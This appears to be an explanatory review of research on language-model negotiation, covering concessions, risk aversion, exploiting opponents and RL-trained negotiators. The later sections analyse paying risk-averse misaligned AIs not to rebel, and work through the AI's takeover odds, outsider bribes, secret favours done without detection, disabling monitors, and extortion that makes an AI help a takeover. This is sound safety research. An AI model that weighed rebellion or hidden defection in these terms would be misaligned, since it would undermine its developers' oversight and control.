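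Technical limits can also make a model look like a bad negotiator. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, against purpose-built programs in a freight market. The models lost to the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, found a trading partner only 2.5% of the time because its responses kept exceeding a 90-second limit on the researchers' single-processor workstation.

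Models have improved at arithmetic and instruction-following since 2024, but the evidence conflicts on how far more capable models solve the problem. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng et al., 2024) found that lightly prompted models already behaved broadly as theory predicts, while *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) argues that greater general ability does not guarantee rational negotiation. A more capable model may simply take more from a less capable one, as *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) found across more than 30 models.

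Risk aversion over money seems unlikely to be the main reason GPT-5.5 concedes. Mikaelson and colleagues found that both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 were close to risk-neutral when choosing between small gambles. GPT-5.5, which came between those two models, still fell a third short of the benchmark in negotiations. This is less clear for Claude models, because Opus 5 was noticeably cautious when choosing for a person.

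### Changing the odds of a breakdown

An experimenter could separate these explanations by varying the chance and the cost of a breakdown while keeping the prices fixed. Suppose a model is selling the house and must get at least $225,000, and the buyer offers $227,000. The experimenter tells the model that if it refuses, the talks will end with probability p, and otherwise the buyer will pay $233,000. The model chooses between a sure gain of $2,000 and a 1 − p chance of gaining $8,000.

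A risk-neutral seller refuses the offer as long as p is below 75%. A seller with square-root utility over the gain refuses only if p is below 50%, because √2,000 is half of √8,000. When p is zero, both refuse, since a higher price is certain. The other explanations predict different patterns:

| Cause of the concession | No chance of breakdown | Rising chance of breakdown | What should change the choice |
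|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | Refuses $227,000 | Accepts before p reaches 75% | A better fallback |
| Agreeableness | Often accepts | Changes little | Offering the same choice without a buyer |
| Weak arithmetic | Sometimes accepts | Switches erratically | Showing the expected gains |
| Ignored instructions | May even accept less than $225,000 | Changes little | Enforcing the minimum automatically |

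Real models may combine several of these faults, so the experimenter would need to repeat the test with each remedy separately. Restating the negotiation as a plain lottery with the same gains and probabilities is especially useful. A model that switches at 75% in the lottery but at 50% in the negotiation is conceding for some reason other than its attitude to monetary risk.

A second check is to pay the seller $1,000 if the talks fail. This raises the risk-neutral seller's switching point from 75% to 86% and the square-root seller's from 50% to 77%, so most of the difference between them should disappear. A seller that concedes out of agreeableness would have no reason to respond this way.

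The closest experiment so far is a second part of *LLM Rationalis?*. Shah and colleagues kept both price limits fixed but varied each side's alternatives to a deal and its time pressure. A strong side had a good alternative and little time pressure, and a weak side had the reverse. The table gives median prices from negotiations in which the other side was neutral and the models had information about the house and comparable sales.

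| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 | $230,000 | $233,800 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $233,800 |

Sellers should get a higher price when their bargaining position is strong, and buyers should pay less when theirs is. Only GPT-4.1-mini's buyers followed this pattern. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano settled at the same price in all four cases, and o4-mini's sellers got $8,700 less when their position was strong. Risk-averse bargainers would have responded to a change in what they stood to lose, so something other than risk aversion seems to explain these results. But Shah and colleagues changed alternatives and time pressure together and did not state the probability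 that talks would break down, so the experiment cannot measure how risk-averse a model is.

Liang and Xu varied how much a rejected offer reduced the value of a later deal. In some bargaining models, this loss has the same effect as a chance of breakdown, but in their experiment the amount was known and the agent did not face a gamble. They call the connection with breakdown an untested analogy and propose testing it by forcing some negotiations to end early, limiting the agents' computing budgets or introducing errors into the way the system reads their offers. Forced endings with a stated probability would come closest to the house-price test above. GPT-5.2 would be a good first subject because it made no loss-making deals in their main experiment.

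## Whether language models can profit from knowing their opponent

A seller that is willing to accept too low a price loses money only if the buyer takes advantage of this. The buyer will often be a language model too, so the danger depends partly on whether these models can use what they know about an opponent to make more profitable offers.

### Telling one side what the other wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce tested whether language models can profit from knowing their opponent, using negotiations over a car. The buyer and seller had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in allowance, model and warranty. In each trial, random weights determined how much each side cared about each term. The researchers scored each side's result from 0 for its worst feasible contract, which was also its walk-away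 point, to 1 for its ideal contract.

In some trials, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A seller who knows the buyer badly wants a truck can offer it in return for a higher price. Qwen3-235B played both sides in 100 negotiations per condition, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The scores below are averages over completed deals.

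| Who knew the other's priorities | Qwen: buyer, seller | Qwen: no deal | DeepSeek: buyer, seller | DeepSeek: no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650, 0.446 | 13% | 0.640, 0.411 | 11% |
| Buyer only | 0.666, 0.440 | 12% | 0.627, 0.448 | 5% |
| Seller only | 0.719, 0.402 | 22% | 0.710, 0.395 | 10% |
| Both | 0.729, 0.419 | 14% | 0.681, 0.440 | 8% |

Informing only the seller helped the buyer, and neither model did better as the seller. With Qwen, the buyer's gain of 0.069 is too large to be chance, though the seller's loss of 0.044 might be. Negotiations also failed more often when only the seller was informed. If failures count as 0, informing the Qwen seller lowers its average from 0.39 to 0.31, while the buyer's stays at about 0.56. With DeepSeek, the buyer still gains when failures are counted this way.

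Informed buyers used the information to identify the seller's priorities. Halfway through a negotiation, their written reasoning scored above 0.7 on a measure of how accurately it identified the seller's top five. But they did not get enough in return for their concessions. When a Qwen agent moved its offer towards its estimate of the other side's preferences, the same offer usually left it no better off, or worse off, on its own top priorities. The better-informed side often made the worst of these trades.

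Qwen sellers conceded the most. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sale prices differed by less than $1,000 on average between sellers that conceded the model or interior and those that did not.

In 123 deals for a sedan, the first price anyone proposed strongly predicted the final price, while the weight each side put on price barely did. This is a correlation, but it suggests that an opponent could gain more by naming a price first than by studying the other side's preferences.

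Cosentino and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by making both agents plan each exchange. Before every offer, each agent had to name something to give up, something to demand and a concrete trade. Among informed Qwen agents, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer offered to adjust the down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering accessories in exchange for cutting the allowance back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense by itself, but together they brought the agents no closer to a deal.

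The prompts may have contributed to the weak bargaining. Both agents were told that "Making a deal is important!" and that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none. An agent with these instructions cannot easily threaten to leave, even if it knows a lot about its opponent.

### From priorities to risk attitudes

The lists described preferences over contract terms, so the study does not show whether models can use knowledge of an opponent's attitude to risk. Some ways of using that knowledge are much simpler than trading concessions across ten terms. For example, a buyer who knows a CARA seller's α can find the lowest price the seller will accept for a gamble by solving one equation. If the buyer's model cannot do the calculation, a short program can. Exploiting an opponent's fear of breakdown is harder because the model has to hold firm over several turns, and Qwen and DeepSeek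 were bad at coordinating their offers over time.

Models seem better at using information about their opponent when only the price is at issue. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, at least matched the TERMS-Bench benchmark when it knew everything about its opponent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a cruder example among older models. Sellers sometimes asked buyers for their budget, and many buyers revealed it despite instructions not to unless necessary. Some sellers then raised their price to match the budget, even above the list price, and the buyers accepted.

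In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, each agent knew how impatient the other was. Impatience weakens a bargainer much as risk aversion does, so the experiment comes closer to testing the effect of a known bargaining weakness. The buyer's share was lower when the buyer was the impatient side than when the seller was, but the drop was only about two fifths of what theory predicts. Some of that drop may have come from impatient agents hurrying to settle rather than from patient ones pressing their advantage.

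The buyer in this experiment also had private information. It knew whether demand for the product would be high or low, while the seller knew only that both were equally likely. A high-demand buyer can try to get better terms by posing as a low-demand one. The seller can respond with an opening offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. Liang and Xu compared the models with a Bayesian equilibrium, in which both sides draw the right conclusions from each other's offers:

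| Outcome | Language models | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reached agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible gain achieved, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share achieved after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |
| Deals that lost money for at least one side | 6.5% | None |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that do not reason before answering, made nearly all the loss-making deals. Delay reduced payoffs across more of the models, and that reduction depends on the steep discounts the experiment applied to each round.

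The models made only partial use of the uncertainty about demand. Sellers that moved first proposed an order of about 60 units on average, midway between the two levels of demand, whereas the benchmark offer would have separated high-demand buyers from low-demand ones. High-demand buyers occasionally pretended to have low demand. Theory predicts that they would do this most when they were impatient, but that was when they did it least.

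### What weaker agents lose to stronger ones

A better negotiator can win without knowing anything in particular about its opponent. Zhu and colleagues had nine models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and houses, with buyer budgets ranging from 20% above the list price to 20% below the seller's cost. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared the results of 39 negotiations that every pairing below completed:

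| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from list price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

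Weak sellers lost more than weak buyers. The last column measures the price, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost earnings. A seller's costs don't fall when it accepts less, so if a product costs the seller 70% of the baseline price, a 14% price cut removes nearly half of the profit. Expensive houses dominate the average payments, so the discounts are a better guide to a typical product.

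Weaker agents also broke their budget and cost limits more often. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 6.3% and 5.8%. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini exceeded their budgets less than 3% of the time and sold below cost less than 1% of the time. The experiment deliberately included budgets too low for any acceptable deal, and no model overspent when its budget was at or above the list price.

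Differences in capability still matter among newer models. In Liang and Xu's experiment, GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned only $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. All of these negotiations ended in a deal. Capability is a less reliable guide to results when the models come from different developers. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gain when selling to the OpenAI and Google flagships, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% when selling to the OpenAI and Alibaba flagships.

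### Losses from skill and losses from caution

A risk-averse buyer accepts worse prices to lose fewer deals, so risk aversion alone can't explain why a buyer gets worse prices and also loses more deals.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, a profile the researchers call cautious. It captured 24% of the gain in the deals it made and closed 86% of the possible deals, while OpenAI's o3 captured 47% and closed 98%. Caution might explain Flash's prices, but it cannot explain why Flash also closed fewer deals.

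The same tournament included 200 products for which no price could benefit both sides. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations and Flash in 9.5%, while a copy of o3 never did. Caution cannot explain these sales, because each was a certain loss.

Some apparent caution comes from misunderstanding a budget. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, buyers' average discounts were almost nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budget than with the tightest. Buyers with the larger budget seemed less willing to risk losing the deal, but they may have treated the budget as the product's value to them, which would lead even a risk-neutral buyer to pay more. For example, if the seller's cost is $70, Nash's bargaining solution gives a price of $85 when the product is worth $100 to the buyer and $95 when it is worth $120. A principal could reduce this problem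 by giving the agent a lower spending limit, at the risk of missing some worthwhile deals.

### Training an opponent to win

Training one negotiator against a fixed opponent measures the danger more directly. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-30B buyer against a seller that used the same model without the training. The buyer's reward was its share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. It received nothing if talks failed and lost a full point if it offered more than its budget. The software prevented the seller from selling below cost, so the buyer could not profit from that mistake.

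On 128 products that it had not seen in training, the buyer took most of the gain:

| Buyer, against the same Qwen3-30B seller | Share of the gain per deal | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 24% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 44% | 92% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 84% | 92% |

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which caused many talks to fail. It then raised its offers a little, and later lowered them again as it became better at keeping the seller in the conversation. In one example, the buyer had a $56 budget for a $70 product. Before training, it opened at $50 and paid $56. After training, it opened at $10, told the seller it could go no higher than $30, and paid $30.

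Risk aversion can explain only a small part of the seller's loss, so the trained buyer must have found other weaknesses. Under Nash's solution, a seller with power utility would keep just 16% of the gain against a risk-neutral buyer if its exponent g were about 0.19. A seller that risk-averse would sell a 50% chance of winning $100 for less than $3.

Some of what the buyer learned also worked against a stronger seller, GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues report 0.41 as both the buyer's share per deal and its average over all talks. The two figures cannot both be right, because a quarter of the talks failed and earned nothing. If 0.41 is the share per deal, the average over all talks is about 0.31, still well above the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 achieved as a buyer against the same seller.

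A simple instruction made the seller much harder to exploit. When the researchers told the Qwen seller to refuse nearly all offers, the trained buyer's share per deal fell to 13%. Judging by the reported rewards, almost nine in ten of these talks still ended in a deal. However, a buyer trained against stubborn sellers might do better, and real customers could go elsewhere.

Training can also improve a negotiator's results without causing an equal loss to its opponent. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained Gemma 4 sellers against two OpenAI models and tested them on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The contracts had seven to ten terms, so a seller could gain by finding trades that suited both sides. The largest seller model's score rose from 0.54 to 0.62, on a scale where 1 is its best possible contract. In the negotiations that closed both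 before and after training, the buyer's loss equalled 93% of the seller's gain. Training at three times the learning rate produced almost the same score, but the buyer's loss was only 48% of the seller's gain.

These sellers learned to name terms early. The largest one named terms in 26% of its opening messages before training, 75% after the first kind of training, and almost 100% after the second. This fits the Salesforce study, where opening prices were important, though Tabacof and Joglekar could not tell whether naming terms early caused the gains.

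An opponent may also learn weaknesses that only some models share. The smallest Gemma seller, when trained at ten times the original learning rate, scored 0.175 higher against Terra than against Sonnet 5. For the other versions of that seller, the gap was between 0.03 and 0.08. Terra is from the model family the seller had practised on. The experiment had only one test buyer from each family, so it cannot show that the shared family caused the gap, but it suggests that practising against a public model could help against other models in the same family.

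Training against a fixed opponent does not always work. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, which roughly doubled their share of the gain per deal. They then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, and most results returned to within two percentage points of their original levels. The researchers attribute this to a reward that gave nothing for walking away, which encouraged the models to close any deal. Liu and colleagues' reward also gave nothing for failed talks, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Bergemann and colleagues awarded up to 1.5 points for correct formatting and consistent offers but at most 1 for the money, which may have weakened the incentive to bargain hard.

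Successful training often teaches a model to sound ready to leave the negotiation. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), the untrained model often conceded too much when it met resistance. After reinforcement learning, phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" appeared in 13.3% of its messages in one bargaining task. These tactics should work especially well on a risk-averse agent, but none of these training experiments varied the opponent's attitude to risk.

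An experimenter could test this by training one buyer against a risk-neutral seller and another against a risk-averse seller with the same bargaining skills. The stakes would have to be high enough for the difference in risk aversion to show. Many everyday products, including the $70 one in Liu and colleagues' example, would be too cheap.

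## Offers and threats to AIs trained to be risk-averse

An opponent normally has to discover that an agent is risk-averse before exploiting it. In their June 2026 report *Risk-Averse AIs*, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill proposed that AI companies deliberately train AIs towards CARA preferences over resources such as money and computing power. If an AI then turned out to be misaligned, with goals its developers did not intend, the company could pay it to cooperate instead of rebelling. But if a small payment can buy the AI's cooperation, an outsider might also buy it, or get it for nothing by threatening the AI.

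### Why $394 is enough

Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and believes it has a 50% chance of seizing all the resources in the universe. If it is risk-neutral, developers would have to offer it more than half of those resources to cooperate, and it would have little reason to believe such a promise.

A CARA AI with α = 0.01 per dollar is much cheaper to satisfy. Its utility never exceeds 1, so a 50% chance of unlimited resources, with nothing if the rebellion fails, has an expected utility of 0.5. Now suppose the developers offer $x for cooperation, and the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. It cooperates if

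0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which means that e^(−0.01x) must be below 1/51, so x must exceed 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393.18. An offer of $394 is therefore enough.

If the AI gives the payment a probability p and a successful rebellion a probability q, the offer has to exceed

(1/α) × ln[p/(p − q)].

For an AI with α = 0.01 and a 50% chance of a successful rebellion, this gives:

| AI's confidence that developers will pay | Smallest offer that works |
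|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 50.1% | $622 |
| 51% | $394 |
| 60% | $180 |
| 90% | $82 |
| 99% | $71 |

The $394 is the present value of all the AI's future pay. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day. A single task would cost even less. If a piece of safety research would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe to do the research, while the CARA AI would want $1.99. Thornley and MacAskill nevertheless recommend paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, partly because a company could misjudge how risk-averse the AI is or how much it trusts the company.

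The idea predates today's language models. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon and Shulman imagined a boxed AI that could either cooperate for a small reward or try to escape, with an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being shut down. They argued that many goals would make an AI prefer the reward. For example, an AI that wants only a few copies of some genome would rather have a trillionth of the universe for certain than a 10% chance of all of it. They also noted that the bargain fails if escape is more likely to succeed than people are to keep their promise, and that small promises are easier to believe. By the formula above, an AI with α = 0.01 would stay in their box for $185 if it were 95% sure of its reward.

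Thornley and MacAskill accept that an extremely powerful AI may be more confident that a takeover would succeed than that it would be paid for cooperating. They hope that weaker AIs will by then have done enough paid safety research to make the powerful one trustworthy. The plan also requires the AI's caution to carry over from small gambles in training to a real chance of takeover. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, caution carried over only partly to very high stakes.

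### How cautious to make it

An AI with α = 0.01 is easy to exploit in ordinary deals, as the sale of a $100 coin toss for $38 showed. Developers could reduce this weakness by aiming for a lower α, but they would then have to pay more for cooperation:

| α per dollar | Payment to prevent rebellion (51% against 50%) | Discount when selling a half-chance of $100 | Most it would pay to avert a 1% chance of losing $500 |
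|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $394 | $12.01 | $90.59 |
| 0.001 | $3,932 | $1.25 | $6.47 |
| 0.0001 | $39,319 | $0.12 | $5.13 |
| 0.000001 | $3.93 million | $0.001 | $5.00 |

*Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that even the AI in the last row could be affordable, since $3.9 million is worth about $1,000 a day and a day of superintelligent labour would be worth much more. This AI would bargain over everyday sums almost exactly as a risk-neutral one would, but it would still be exploitable at higher stakes. For example, it would sell a 50% chance of $1 million for about $380,000.

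The proposal also sets an upper limit on α, because an AI that is too cautious would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With these numbers, the AI prefers theft when α is above about 0.07. An outsider could also tempt such an AI with a few dollars that it is almost certain to receive.

### Rival offers

A risk-neutral AI values the developers' offer, a 51% chance of $394, at $201. An outsider could therefore outbid the developers by promising a little over $20,000, even if the AI thought the outsider had only a 1% chance of paying. The CARA AI would refuse. If it thinks the outsider has a 50% chance or less of paying, it prefers the developers' offer to any amount the outsider could promise.

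An outsider cannot make up for lower credibility by offering more, but a more credible outsider can offer very little. If the AI were 90% sure the outsider would pay, it would prefer the outsider's $82 to the developers' $394.

Thornley and MacAskill expect developers' offers to be more credible than outsiders' offers. When an outsider makes an offer, the AI has to consider that it may be a test, that someone may be monitoring the conversation, and that the outsider may not pay. Developers can publicly commit to paying and build a record of doing so.

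Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher who commented on an early draft, objected that risk-averse AIs are easy to manipulate and that adversaries seem to have the advantage. Mallen has a similar worry about other AIs that can be satisfied with little. If a company can give such an AI what it wants, so can a rival AI or a group of people trying to seize power, perhaps without breaking into the company's systems.

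Thornley replied that risk aversion helps the developers here. Once offers reach about $500, the AI cares almost entirely about which one is more credible, and developers can see what the AI does and adjust its pay accordingly. They can also send it large numbers of fake approaches, so that it learns to distrust real ones. If the AI were not risk-averse, an adversary could overcome these advantages by promising it a large enough sum.

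The AI may not have to choose between the two offers, however. It could take the outsider's money, do a secret favour and keep its salary if nobody notices. Suppose it is certain of $500 in future pay as long as it stays loyal, and loses all of that if the developers catch it. The table shows what it would want for the favour:

| Chance of getting caught | Risk-neutral AI, cash in advance | CARA AI, cash in advance | Trust the CARA AI needs if the outsider pays later |
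|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any sum | Any sum | Any |
| 1% | $5 | $91 | 60% |
| 10% | $50 | $276 | 94% |

The last column shows the level of trust the CARA AI needs if the outsider promises an unlimited sum. Below that level, the AI refuses any offer. Risk aversion thus makes a well-paid, well-monitored AI harder to bribe, but it does not protect against bribes for favours that the developers cannot detect.

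Mallen's objection is stronger when there are many copies of the AI. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying every copy, because each may care only about its own pay. But an outsider who wants a file stolen or a monitor disabled may need to win over only one copy, perhaps one that has come to doubt the company's promises.

The developers' credibility is also limited. They control almost everything the AI sees, so it has reason to doubt their evidence, and fake offers in tests could make it doubt real ones from the company. Thornley and MacAskill suggest reserving certain channels for offers that are always genuine. Developers could then test the AI's loyalty through other channels without making their own promises less credible.

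### Bargaining with someone else's money

A company may want the AI to be cautious about its own pay but risk-neutral about a client's money. *Risk-Averse AIs* derives a payment rule that makes an AI's utility rise in step with its reward in training. The same mathematics works for a single deal on behalf of a principal. If the principal gains x, it pays the AI

−(1/α) × ln(1 − kx),

where k is a small constant. Substituting this sum into the CARA utility function gives 1 − e^(ln(1 − kx)), which is just kx. Every extra dollar for the principal adds the same amount to the AI's utility, so the AI chooses whatever gives the principal the highest average gain. As with any CARA agent, the money it already has doesn't affect the choice.

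With α = 0.01 and k = 0.0001, the AI earns:

| Principal's gain | AI's pay | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1.01 | 1.0% |
| $1,000 | $10.54 | 1.1% |
| $5,000 | $69.31 | 1.4% |
| $9,000 | $230.26 | 2.6% |
| $9,990 | $690.78 | 6.9% |

The pay grows without limit as the gain approaches $10,000, so the principal must choose a k that keeps the largest possible gain below 1/k. If the principal loses money, the formula gives a negative number and the AI pays a fine.

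Suppose the principal owns the 50% chance of $100. Selling it for $38 would earn the AI 38 cents, while keeping it gives the AI a 50% chance of $1.01, which it values at 50 cents, so it refuses any price below $50. The formula also helps the principal when the AI divides a fixed $100 with a risk-neutral opponent. Under Nash's solution, the principal gets $50, while a CARA agent that keeps the money itself gets $44.29.

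A flat 1% commission would work almost as well as the formula at these stakes, because the AI would have only $1 of its own at risk. It would sell the 50% chance of $100 for $49.88. But it would sell a 50% chance of $5,000 for $2,191, which is $309 below the average payoff. Under the formula, it would accept no less than $2,500.

If the AI makes several deals that tend to succeed or fail together, paying it for each one separately no longer makes it exactly risk-neutral. The rule in *Risk-Averse AIs* corrects for this by multiplying k by e^(αA), where A is what the AI has earned so far. The AI is then paid more for later gains, which offsets the lower utility of each extra dollar.

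The principal must also be able to measure the gain. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, considered an AI that advises people on how to align a more powerful successor. If the AI is paid only when people accept its plan, it earns more by writing a plan that looks good than by giving honest advice. Thornley answered that the AI should receive its basic pay for following instructions and doing nothing suspicious, whether or not people accept the plan. It would get a bonus later if people survive and come to approve of its work. The delay means the offer must be larger, but not by much. At a 10% discount rate, a payment in five years must be about $633 to be worth $394 today.

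With this pay, the AI still cares about its own money, so an opponent can bribe it. When the AI sells the half-chance for $38 instead of $50, the principal loses $12 on average but the AI loses only about 12 cents. A guaranteed 13 cents from the buyer would be enough to make the AI accept $38. Multiplying k by ten would raise the necessary bribe to about $1.26, but it would also raise the AI's pay about tenfold. Banning side payments would be cheaper if the principal could enforce the ban.

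### The price of a small threat

An opponent can also threaten the AI's own money. Suppose the AI believes that refusing a demand carries a 1% chance of losing $500. The average loss is $5, and a risk-neutral AI would pay no more than that to remove the danger. The CARA AI with α = 0.01 would pay up to

100 × ln(0.99 + 0.01 × e^5) ≈ $90.59.

A monopoly insurer could charge the same AI the same price for full cover.

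The price rises quickly with the size of the threatened loss:

| Loss threatened, at a 1% chance | Average loss | Most the CARA AI would pay |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.50 | $0.65 |
| $100 | $1 | $1.70 |
| $500 | $5 | $90.59 |
| $1,000 | $10 | $539.93 |
| $2,000 | $20 | $1,539.48 |

Beyond about $1,000, each further dollar at risk adds almost a dollar to what the AI would pay to avert the risk. Its utility has no lower limit, so a large enough loss can justify a large payment even if it is very unlikely. For example, the AI would pay $177 to avert a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000, an average loss of two thousandths of a cent. But it would pay at most $1.01 for a 1% chance of any prize, however large, because its utility has an upper limit.

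An AI acting for a principal might use the principal's money to protect its own pay. Under the formula above, with k = 0.0001, an AI that believed it had a 1% chance of losing $500 of its own pay would give up the principal's entire $5,000 gain to remove that risk.

The AI's losses are limited if it cares only about the resources it holds and those resources cannot fall below zero. An AI with $394 would pay $41 to avert a 1% chance of losing everything. But an AI with $3,940 would pay $3,479 to avert the same risk, because the few hundred dollars it would keep provide nearly all of its utility. Paying AIs generously, as Thornley and MacAskill recommend, would therefore let an extortionist take more.

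### When the AI gives in

An adversary may want the AI's help instead of its money. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raised two such cases with Thornley, one in which the AI's utility has a lower bound and one in which it doesn't.

In the first case, the AI cares only about its own resources. A foreign adversary threatens to bomb the AI's data centres and leave it with nothing unless it secretly helps with a takeover. The adversary also promises to protect the AI's wealth for ever if the takeover succeeds. Dai suggested that the AI would give in to minimise its risk of ruin.

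Thornley replied that the developers can also leave the AI with nothing, by stopping its pay, and that the AI has more reason to believe they would do so if it misbehaved. The developers can watch the AI closely and need only cancel its salary, while the adversary would have to carry out a military strike that might fail. The adversary also might not know whether the AI had obeyed, so it could strike an AI that had helped or spare one that had refused. The AI might also suspect that the threat is a test.

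Suppose the AI expects a 5% chance of a strike if it refuses and a 3% chance if it helps. If it helps, there is also a 20% chance that the developers catch it and stop its pay. Helping carries a 22% risk of ruin, compared with 5% for refusing, so the AI refuses. If the developers had only a 1% chance of catching it, helping would carry a risk of about 4%, and the AI would give in. The size of its fortune doesn't affect this choice, because both sides threaten to take all of it.

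In Dai's second case, the AI's utility has no lower bound. The case uses an example from *Risk-Averse AIs*, in which the AI wants blue paperclips to exist and hates red ones. Its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, and each dollar pays for one blue paperclip. The adversary threatens to launch red paperclips into space and then destroy the Earth, for instance by starting a nuclear war, so that nobody can make more blue ones.

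Thornley's answer depends on the difference between preventing a catastrophe and mitigating it. For this AI, making 394 blue paperclips reduces the badness of a catastrophe, measured by e^(−0.01p), to about 1/51 of what it would otherwise be. The AI therefore values receiving and spending its pay before a catastrophe almost as much as preventing the catastrophe.

*Risk-Averse AIs* illustrates this with a 20% chance that 2,000 red paperclips will appear unless the AI takes over. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success would halve that risk to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but the AI has a 51% chance of receiving its $394. That leaves a 9.8% chance that the paperclips appear and the AI isn't paid, and a 10.2% chance that they appear and it is. Since the outcome is about one fifty-first as bad when the AI is paid, the two risks together are equivalent to a risk of just under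 10% without payment, so the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate.

Thornley applies the same reasoning to threats. The worst outcome needs two things to go wrong: the adversary carries out the threat, and the AI's attempt at mitigation fails. The AI gives in if

P(threat carried out | refuses) / P(threat carried out | gives in)

is larger than

P(mitigation fails | gives in) / P(mitigation fails | refuses).

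The adversary tries to raise the first ratio by making its actions depend on what the AI does. The developers try to raise the second by paying the AI if it stays loyal and stopping its pay if it does not. Here is one example of each result:

| | If the AI refuses | If the AI gives in | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers have more influence** | | | |
| Adversary carries out the threat | 4% | 2% | 2 |
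| Mitigation fails | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Both happen | 0.4% | 1.2% | The AI refuses |
| **Adversary has more influence** | | | |
| Adversary carries out the threat | 4% | 0.5% | 8 |
| Mitigation fails | 30% | 60% | 2 |
| Both happen | 1.2% | 0.3% | The AI gives in |

Thornley thinks developers would very likely win this contest, for the same reasons as in the first case. The adversary would also have to know what the AI hates, which developers might be able to keep secret. Developers would have to guard that information carefully, because one of the main uses Thornley and MacAskill suggest for payments is getting misaligned AIs to reveal their goals.

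An adversary might get the AI to disobey without threatening it, by warning it, truthfully or not, that following its instructions would make a catastrophe more likely. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, an AI that is at least 50% sure of receiving and spending its pay even in a catastrophe will tolerate roughly a doubling of the risk. It must be 90% sure to tolerate a tenfold increase and 99.9% sure to tolerate a thousandfold increase. If the AI starts out believing that the risk is one in a billion, persuading it that the risk is really one in a million could be enough to make it disobey.

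### Harms that nobody can offset

Dai objected that the AI cannot mitigate some harms. If an adversary launches a million red paperclips and then starts a nuclear war, the AI's salary will not help, whichever side it took. The developers' ratio is then about 1, so the adversary needs a ratio only slightly above 1, and even a very improbable threat can work. If the AI thinks the chance of war is one in a million after it refuses and one in two million after it obeys, it should give in.

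Thornley's main answer is that developers could promise extra pay to any AI that produces credible evidence of a threat. The AI could spend the money on mitigation, but would get it only by refusing and reporting the adversary. If this lowered the chance of failed mitigation from 60% to 6% for an AI that refuses, and left it at 60% for one that gives in, the developers' ratio would rise from 1 to 10.

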